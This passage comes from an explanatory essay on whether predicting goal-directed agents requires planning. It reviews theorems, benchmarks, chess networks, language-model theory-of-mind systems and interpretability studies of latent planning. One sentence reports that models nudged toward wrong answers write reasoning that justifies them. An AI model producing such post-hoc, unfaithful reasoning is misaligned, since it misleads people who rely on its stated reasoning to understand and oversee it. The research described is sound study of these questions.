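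If players may now take up to four counters, the best move from 18 is to take three, which leaves a multiple of five. A planner that knows about the change finds this move by searching as before, while the observer's rule gives the wrong answer. She could have learned a more general rule: leave a multiple of the limit plus one. That would cover the new limit but not, say, a ban on repeating the opponent's last move. The argument that new situations require planning is therefore stronger when the predictor has to handle a wider range of changes. Nobody knows a simple rule like this for chess, or for mazes with many locked doors, but a trained network might learn an approximate one.

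### Turning a predictor into an agent

Suppose a predictor always correctly predicts what skilled agents do. Someone who wants the blue gem can use it to predict what a skilled agent with that goal would do in her position, take that step, and repeat the process from the next square. She will reach the gem as efficiently as the agent would. The predictions for all situations together form a policy for reaching the blue gem, and she can get a policy for any other goal by predicting what an agent with that goal would do.

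Perfect prediction of skilled agents is therefore enough for skilled action. But this is a fact about the predictor's outputs, so it does not show that anything plans at run time. A complete table like the one Block imagined would give the same answers, and the observer could use the remainder rule to win every winnable heap game. No one compares actions in either case. Even the person who asks the questions only chooses a goal and follows instructions.

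Predictions are a less reliable way to choose actions when the predictor makes mistakes. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and a single wrong step ruins the plan, a 20-step plan will succeed only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). A predictor can also be accurate because it reproduces people's mistakes. If it predicts that people will walk up to a locked door without the key, anyone who follows its predictions will do the same.

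### World models in capable agents

A planner needs a goal and a model of the world. If good predictors had to contain such a model, they would have much of what planning requires. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents. The environment is an MDP without rewards, where the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of stages, such as reaching a machine and then repairing it, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of stages in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

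Someone who knows only what such an agent would do for each goal can work out how the environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and we want to infer this figure from the agent's choices. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so a capable agent bets on "more" when k is six and on "at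 most" when k is seven. From the switch at seven out of ten, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is about 0.7. More pushes would give a finer estimate.

Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse planning derives the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues' method derives the model from a policy and its goals. They tested it on an agent trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for it. The method still recovered a model of the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

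The theorem is about agents, but it also applies to some predictors. If a predictor correctly states what a capable agent would do for every goal, its answers are that agent's policy, and the same bets recover the same model. Many predictors give probabilities instead of a single action, which the original proof did not allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe. Random choice makes the recovered model less accurate, and the proof for random agents requires a failure rate below one half.

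The argument requires a predictor that is right about agents who are good at achieving goals with many stages, including goals as odd as the bet on the door. Few predictors have to be this accurate, and one could predict people's daily journeys accurately without containing any information about how often stiff doors open. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions needs no world model, so a predictor of such agents doesn't need one either.

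The recovered model may also be wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs, their method recovers the world as the agent believes it to be. Similarly, if somebody has borrowed a man's umbrella from his office without his knowing, a predictor that was right about what he would do would encode a world in which the umbrella is still there.

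Having a world model is not the same as planning with it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A complete table of moves would satisfy the theorem, since anyone could run the bets on it. The result is good evidence that a very general predictor cannot succeed without containing information about how the world works, but it doesn't show how the predictor uses that information.

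### Networks trained to predict planners

Trained networks provide a more direct test of whether a predictor can work in new situations without a built-in planner. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an early example, ToMnet, to predict agents in 11-by-11 grids with random walls and four objects. In one experiment, each agent used value iteration to plan its route, based on its own preferences among the objects and a small penalty for every move.

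ToMnet has three parts. The first summarises an agent's past episodes as a short list of numbers that describes its character. The second does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third combines both summaries with the present scene to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. Rabinowitz and colleagues designed the network to amortise its inference and built no planner into it.

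After observing an agent follow a single path, ToMnet could predict what that agent would do in a new maze. It learned to identify agents that were penalised heavily for each step, and predicted that they would take the nearest object. Even for an agent it had never observed, it predicted sensible behaviour, such as taking the only object within reach.

ToMnet also predicted how agents with false beliefs would act. In a later experiment, agents could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around them, and the objects sometimes changed places. When this happened out of an agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would carry on as before. It did so even when ToMnet had been trained without such changes, although it did not learn a sharp boundary between what an agent could and could not see.

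These results count against the view that only a built-in planner can predict planners in new layouts. But the same random process generated the training and test mazes, so the test layouts were new but of a familiar kind. Two benchmarks from 2021 used test cases that differed more from the training data.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) bases its test on infant experiments, including the one with the jumping circle. A model is shown an animated agent and then rates how surprising two endings are. Its accuracy is the proportion of pairs in which it rates as more surprising the ending that does not fit the agent's goals or the obstacles. Guessing would score 0.50, and an individual human scored 0.91. The researchers compared an extended version of ToMnet with an inverse planner.

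| Test cases | Extended ToMnet | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| A new type of trial within a familiar scenario | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| A new scenario | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The network did nearly as well as an individual human on familiar kinds of trial, but much worse on new ones. One new kind paired a possible ending with one in which the agent went straight through a solid wall. The network was right on only 5 per cent of these pairs, almost always rating the impossible ending as less surprising than the possible one.

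This comparison favours the inverse planner, but it does not isolate the effect of planning, because Shu and colleagues also gave that model a physics engine and a built-in representation of objects. A planner without the constraint that walls are solid would also have predicted a path through the wall.

Results from the other benchmark show more clearly that networks can learn to approximate a planner's choice of route without learning to infer the agent's goal. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, trained three networks on simple scenes in a grid and tested them on new combinations. In 93 to 99 per cent of cases where an obstacle disappeared, the networks correctly expected the agent to take the new efficient path instead of repeating the old one. But they were at or below chance when they had to infer which of two objects an agent preferred. About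 70 per cent of the time, two of them predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before.

A harder task did require working out consequences several steps ahead. A removable barrier enclosed the object, so the agent had to fetch a key and put it in a lock before it could reach the object. The networks had seen keys and barriers in training, but the barrier had always enclosed the agent. They scored between 47 and 63 per cent, and tended to predict that the agent would head straight for the object. We would expect this kind of failure if the argument from new situations is right.

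Gandhi and colleagues did not test an inverse planner. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) tested one in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, and it scored 99.7 per cent on both the preference and enclosed-object tasks. But they wrote the rules for keys, locks and barriers into the model by hand, and gave it the exact positions of everything in the scene. Some of the networks' failures were also due to their older designs. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold found that a video transformer, a newer kind of network, matched infants' responses more closely than the earlier networks did.

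### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Later work has reduced the gap from both sides. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a simulated pedestrian's beliefs and preferences, then use those estimates to predict which of 24 places the pedestrian was walking to. They compared it with an inverse planner whose assumptions about walking closely matched the simulator's.

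Halfway along the path, the network predicted the right destination 36.3 per cent of the time and the planner 34.8 per cent. For walkers the network had not been trained on, the planner was more accurate, at 40.4 per cent compared with the network's 36.1 per cent. With unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs, the two were about equally accurate after three quarters of the path, at 47.9 and 48.3 per cent.

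Once the whole path was visible, the planner scored 93.1 per cent and the network only 55.6. This difference is weak evidence about planning, because the whole path includes the destination and the network averages over every step, which reduces the weight of the last one. The tests also changed the walkers and their beliefs but not the map, and a planner should have the greatest advantage on new maps.

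Inverse planners no longer need a researcher to write down the rules of each new situation. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn a written description into a formal task, then ran an inverse planner on it. They tested this system on mazes with changed rules, such as doors that need two keys or keys that open only doors of a different colour. The system's judgments matched people's better than those of larger models that answered directly, although newer models have since overtaken those larger models.

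The match was significantly worse when a language model drew the conclusions from the same formal description. This is evidence that the inverse planner contributed something beyond a correct statement of the rules. But the change removed both the planner and Bayes' rule, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from each.

### Predicting chess players

Chess is a more demanding test than a small maze because most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and a good move may depend on what happens many moves later. There are also enough recorded games to train a large network on human choices.

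*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict the moves of ordinary chess players. Each network was trained on 12 million games from one band of online ratings, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. Maia gives a probability for every legal move without searching ahead. It predicted about half of all moves correctly, and was most accurate when the network's band matched the player's. Stockfish, a very strong program that searches deeply, chose the same move as the player only about 33 to 41 per cent of the time.

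Stockfish plans far better than Maia, but it predicts ordinary players badly because it finds moves they overlook and avoids mistakes they make. Adding a standard search to Maia also made its predictions worse. So in positions it has never seen, Maia can predict people who plan more accurately than a program that plans well can. But it still misses about half of the moves, and some of these may depend on calculations that the players made and Maia did not.

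Stronger players calculate further, so search should help more in predicting them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a search that does not stray too far from a network trained to imitate people. Such a compromise can take this form:

P(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the imitation network's probability for move a, Q(a) is the value the search gives it, and a larger λ keeps the result closer to the network's probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the search values them at 0.5 and 0.7. With λ = 0.2, the probability of the second move rises from 0.40 to 0.64. With λ = 0.05, it rises to 0.97, which would be accurate only for a player who almost always finds the better move.

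In chess and Go, this restrained search predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone and also played better. But the gain from search can be small. It was about two percentage points in the 2023 chess study by Jacob, Gupta and Andreas.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network to predict the output of a planner, the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated the possible moves in each position from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. A network with 270 million parameters learned to estimate these values and played the move with the highest estimate, without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level.

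This is the clearest case of amortised planning at scale. Most of the positions the network met in play were new to it, so it could not have relied on remembered moves. It had learned to approximate the results of searches that Stockfish ran beforehand. "Without search" means that the program running the network does not search, but the network itself could still look ahead in some form.

The approximation also has gaps. The network's rating was only 2299 when it played other programs, which exploit small errors more reliably than people do. Its input includes the current position but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a repetition is about to end the game in a draw. In winning positions it sometimes moved without making progress, because many moves looked almost equally certain to win. A planner that searched for the quickest win would have had a basis for choosing among them.

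### When added planning improves a prediction

Later chess models use search selectively. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model, Allie, on human games, including how long players thought about each move. Even without search, Allie predicted moves better than earlier models. The researchers then let it search longer in positions where a person would probably think longer. In games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 rating points, a much closer match than without search or with a fixed amount of search. These games measured how well Allie matched a player's strength, which is easier than predicting each move.

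Search can make predictions more accurate for one group of players and less accurate for another. It affects accuracy only in positions where it changes the predicted move. Suppose it does so in 8 per cent of positions (the figures are again invented). If strong players choose the move found by search in 55 per cent of these positions and the network's original choice in 30 per cent, search raises accuracy by two percentage points (0.08 × 0.25). If weaker players choose the move found by search in 25 per cent and the original choice in 50 per cent, search lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

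An approximation is therefore enough when a predictor's training covers the kinds of situations it will be used on, as Maia's and ToMnet's did, even if every case is new. Planning improves a prediction when the training does not cover the case, the predictor has the relevant rules, and the agent is capable enough to find the same plan as the planner. The enclosed-object case in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark meets all three conditions.

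Chess with one changed rule would test this more fairly than either benchmark, because a network and a planner could have the same information. Researchers could tell both that pawns may also move one square sideways, for example, and ask them to predict how experienced players will move in their first game under the new rule. A network that had learned only from ordinary chess should predict poorly wherever the best move depends on the change. But the players would also have habits from ordinary chess, and would probably overlook some of the new moves. The best predictor might therefore search with the new rule but give extra weight to the moves people make in ordinary chess.

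## Language models as predictors, and planning found inside networks

Unlike a chess network, which learns only from chess games, a language model learns from text about almost everything people do. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of documents. The writers usually had goals, and so did many of the people they wrote about. Knowing those goals helps to predict the next line of a negotiation, a detective story or a set of directions. Developers don't build a planner into the model, so if it predicts people well, either an approximation of planning is enough or training has produced a planner.

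Most current models, however, learn to act as well as to predict, because developers train them further with rewards for good answers after the prediction stage. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may compare alternatives. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit when the plan appears in the model's output, and implicit when it exists only in the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each token. Explicit plans are easy to find, but they may not show how the model reached its answer. When researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes out reasoning that justifies that answer, so the answer may have come before the reasoning.

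### Stories about false beliefs

In the classic false-belief story, Sally puts something away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. In 2023, most language models did worse than children aged seven to ten on some tests of this kind. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated the tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. All of them got full marks on the basic stories. Only Grok 3 mini lost marks on questions about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 also correctly explained every story about lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs.

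A model could pass such tests by recognising the story. The Sally-Anne test is well known, and the models' reasoning sometimes included a remark that the story was a classic example of it. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 failed when small changes to a story altered the right answer. Those altered stories are now public too, so de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new questions using the same kinds of change. Claude got full marks on ten of them with reasoning on, but only 7 points out of 10 on the same questions with reasoning off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

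Claude got no marks on the other four questions, with or without reasoning, and no model got more than half marks on any of them. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest, though the flower was presumably now on top of the suitcase, where he would see it as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues argue that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene, and that a shortcut could not explain the models' success on so many other tasks. But in its reasoning, Claude called this problem a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer, as it would if it were following a stored pattern. The successes are fair evidence that these models can keep track of who knows what, but the flower story suggests that a familiar plot can override this ability.

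Even a perfect score would reveal little about planning, because predicting where Sally will look requires hardly any planning, as in the example of Vicki and her violin. These tests also measure only prediction. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes prediction from the ability to plan how to change what someone else thinks, and argues that language models can persuade people without that ability.

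### Language models inside inverse planning

In 2025, several groups used language models to do part of the work of inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) introduced a system called LAIP. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a "scalable Bayesian planner". *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automated the choice of model. LIRAS, a system by Ying and colleagues, turns a written description into a formal task and runs an inverse planner on it.

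| System | Source of the hypotheses | Source of the action probabilities | What applies Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAIP | Language model | Language model | Ordinary arithmetic |
| Scalable Bayesian planner | The test item | Language model | Ordinary arithmetic |
| AutoToM | Language model | Language model | Ordinary arithmetic |
| LIRAS | Language model | Planner | Inference program |

Only LIRAS contains an explicit planner. The others, including the one with "planner" in its name, use a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given goal and belief is to take each action. The rest of the Bayesian calculation stays the same.

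Gelpí and colleagues tested LAIP on a task modelled on the food trucks. In one scenario, an agent that can see only a Chinese restaurant walks on through two more rooms, finds the Japanese restaurant closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. The agent probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o had proposed 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes, including this ranking. When GPT-4o judged the hypotheses directly, it gave this ranking a probability of 1.2 per cent, or 11.9 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. LAIP used the same model to predict how the agent would act under each hypothesis, then applied Bayes' rule to the predictions, which gave the ranking a probability of 48.4 per cent. In another scenario, where the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still turned back, LAIP gave the ranking only 0.3 per cent.

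GPT-4o could therefore provide usable information about how people act but did not combine it well when asked for the conclusion. In one version of LAIP, the language model also did the Bayesian arithmetic. This made no difference with GPT-4o, but two of the smaller models did significantly worse.

The scalable Bayesian planner, by Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, uses a small language model to correct a much larger one with 405 billion parameters. They trained the small model on 1,000 simulated episodes of household activity, each labelled with the person's goal, beliefs and actions. The system multiplies the large model's probability for an action by the ratio of the small model's probability after training to its probability before training, then rescales the results.

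In an invented example, a person wants wine and could open either the cabinet or the fridge. The large model gives each action a probability of 0.5. Training has raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowered its probability for the fridge from 0.6 to 0.4. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.75 for the cabinet and 0.5 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.33 for the fridge. Dividing each by their sum makes the cabinet's probability 0.69. If the system gives the same action a probability of 0.23 when the person wants milk, seeing the person open the cabinet triples the odds that they want wine rather than milk.

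The small model learned directly which actions go with which goals and beliefs, so this is amortised planning. In settings that were not in its training, such as a medieval castle and outer space, the system scored about 80 per cent, nearly as high as in the apartment. This is good evidence that it had not just memorised apartments, though people may search a castle much as they search an apartment. In a separate comparison on planning tasks in the same simulator, smaller language models became less accurate as the number of steps grew, while the largest one stayed accurate. Both a planner with limited time and a stored approximation trained on few long plans would do worse on longer plans.

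AutoToM selects which mental states to include in its model, whereas researchers decide this in advance for LAIP and the scalable Bayesian planner. It starts with a minimal model of the latest moment, then adds variables, such as a goal, or earlier moments until the answer is certain enough. It scores each candidate model by the certainty of its answer minus a small penalty for each mental variable. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. A model with only the roses' state, what Kavya observes and what she believes gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought they were fresh. That was too uncertain to accept, so AutoToM added her goal and her action of arranging the roses, which makes sense if she thinks they are fresh.

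All three systems without a planner did much better on benchmarks than the plain models they were compared with. One common benchmark, MMToM-QA, consists of questions about what a person searching a simulated apartment wants or believes.

| System and test | Score | Plain model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAIP, MMToM-QA goal questions, text only | 67.5% | GPT-4: 34.0% | 74.0% |
| Scalable Bayesian planner, all MMToM-QA questions, video and text | 81.3% | GPT-4V: 44.0% | 93.0% |
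| AutoToM, average over five benchmarks | 80.9% | GPT-4o: 63.4% | – |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so the gaps may be much smaller with current models. But reasoning alone did not close them in 2025, when DeepSeek R1 scored 61.5 per cent on the text-only version of the full MMToM-QA test and the scalable Bayesian planner scored 77.8 per cent.

The researchers compared LIRAS's judgments with human ratings rather than correct answers. On the original food-truck scenes, its correlations with people's judgments were 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached 0.52 and 0.45. They also changed the rules in some mazes to test whether each system would adjust its judgments. In one maze, an agent walks up and then turns right, towards a blue key. If each key opens one door, people think the agent wants gem B, because there were nearer keys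 for the other gems. If a key can open several doors, the blue key also leads to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS made the same adjustment, but the plain models still favoured B.

Over all the mazes with reusable keys, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.75 for LIRAS and 0.52 for o3. But when keys opened doors of a different colour, o3 matched people slightly better, at 0.79 compared with 0.74 for LIRAS. A language model without a built-in planner can therefore cope with some new rules, at least when it reasons at length before answering.

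None of these studies replaced the planner's action probabilities with a language model's while keeping everything else the same. Ying and colleagues tried to run AutoToM on their scenes, but the vision models they used could not describe the scenes accurately enough. A fair comparison would give both systems the same formal description of each maze and the same hypotheses. Researchers still use language models in place of planners. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model to predict what its human partner would do under each possible goal, without computing an optimal policy for each.

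### Plans in the activations

The language models in these systems may have learned to plan internally. To find out, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads particular information from a network's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that finding information about future output is not enough to show planning. A probe could read the coming numbers from a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although continuing that sequence takes no planning. Researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as it would if the network were using a plan.

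Some of the evidence comes from networks that learned to act. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues reported mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent had learned from rewards, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Probes found plans in its activations, and changing those plans changed its behaviour. The agent began to benefit from extra computing time at the same stage of training as the plans appeared. Its planning resembled a search running forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

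This is good evidence that a network can learn to plan at run time without anyone designing it to do so. But the agent was solving its own puzzles, so the result does not show that a network trained to predict others would also learn to plan.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Language models are a more relevant case because they are first trained to predict text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. In the main example, as described by Maar and colleagues, the first line is about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit. Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" much more often, and the earlier words changed to suit the new ending.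 When they inserted a representation of "green", the model could end the line with "green" even though it didn't rhyme.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This usually changed the rhyme of the second line and some of the words leading up to it. They also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending. All the models, including those trained only to predict text, chose the intended rhyme more often than chance. Some of this success could come from the subject matter, since a first line ending in "fright" may lead to a second line about darkness, which suits "night" whether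 or not the model had already chosen that word.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. They require that a planned word cause the model both to write that word later and to prepare the text in between. In their simplest test, the model must give the job title of someone who handles financial records. To write "an" correctly, it must already represent "accountant". The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters used "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features that represented the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

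Couplets gave a weaker result. Changing the rhyme features led the larger Qwen models to produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom plan the whole line around it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps to explain why the studies differ. Ma and Rui found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models seemed to use the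 last word of the first line when producing the rhyme.

Changing the activations at that last word may therefore do little more than change which word the second line has to rhyme with. A successful intervention there does not show that the model had already chosen its ending. The strongest evidence that a model settles on a particular word in advance comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is based on a few examples, and outside researchers cannot examine the model.

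Even in Haiku, the experiments show a target that shapes the words before it, which is only part of planning. A planner also compares ways of reaching its target. The Sokoban agent comes closer to doing that, and the difference may lie partly in how the networks learn. Hanna and Ameisen note that a model learning to predict text always sees the correct earlier words. If it fails to predict "an", the word still appears in the text, and the model can go on to predict "accountant". A network that learns by acting has to continue from the results of its own earlier choices, so it may face more pressure to plan.

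### Whose plan is it?

When a language model continues a poem, it predicts the next word the poet would write. Its activations at the end of the first line depend only on the text so far, so they are the same whether the model is about to write the second line or predict one that a poet has already written. In a model trained purely on prediction, activations representing the rhyme "rabbit" are therefore as much an estimate of the poet's intention as a plan for the model's own words. Further training with rewards could make the plan differ from the estimate, because the model would then learn which endings earn rewards as well as which ones poets choose.

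Predicting a poet is a special case, though, because the poet's actions are the words themselves. In a story about somebody walking through a maze, planning the next sentence is different from planning the walker's actions. The model might prepare to end a sentence with "key" without having worked out why the walker needs one.

Researchers could separate the two with a story about Anna and Ben, who both want a gem behind a door to the east. The door is locked and the key is to the west. Anna knows this, but Ben thinks the door is open. The model has to predict each person's first step in one word, which should be "west" for Anna and "east" for Ben. If the model predicts Anna's step by planning, its activations before it answers should represent fetching the key, although the answer does not mention a key. Suppressing that representation should change the prediction for Anna but not for Ben.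 Researchers could then ask the model which way it would go itself. If the suppression also changed that answer, the model would be using one process to predict Anna's step and choose its own, much as simulation theory proposes for people.

This would not rule out a learned association between locked doors and keys. Doering and colleagues have shown that a network can respond sensibly to such changes without planning a route. Their network predicts a destination directly from its estimates of a pedestrian's beliefs and preferences. When they marked a place as closed in the estimated beliefs, the network rated it a less likely destination, though the effect was complex.

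The experiment therefore needs a choice between routes. Suppose Anna can reach the gem in 6 steps by fetching the key, or in 9 by an open path to the north. Researchers would look for the model's representations of both routes and their lengths, then change the represented length of the key route while leaving the story unchanged. If the model compares the routes, it should still predict "west" when that length is raised from 6 to 8, but predict "north" when it is raised to 10.
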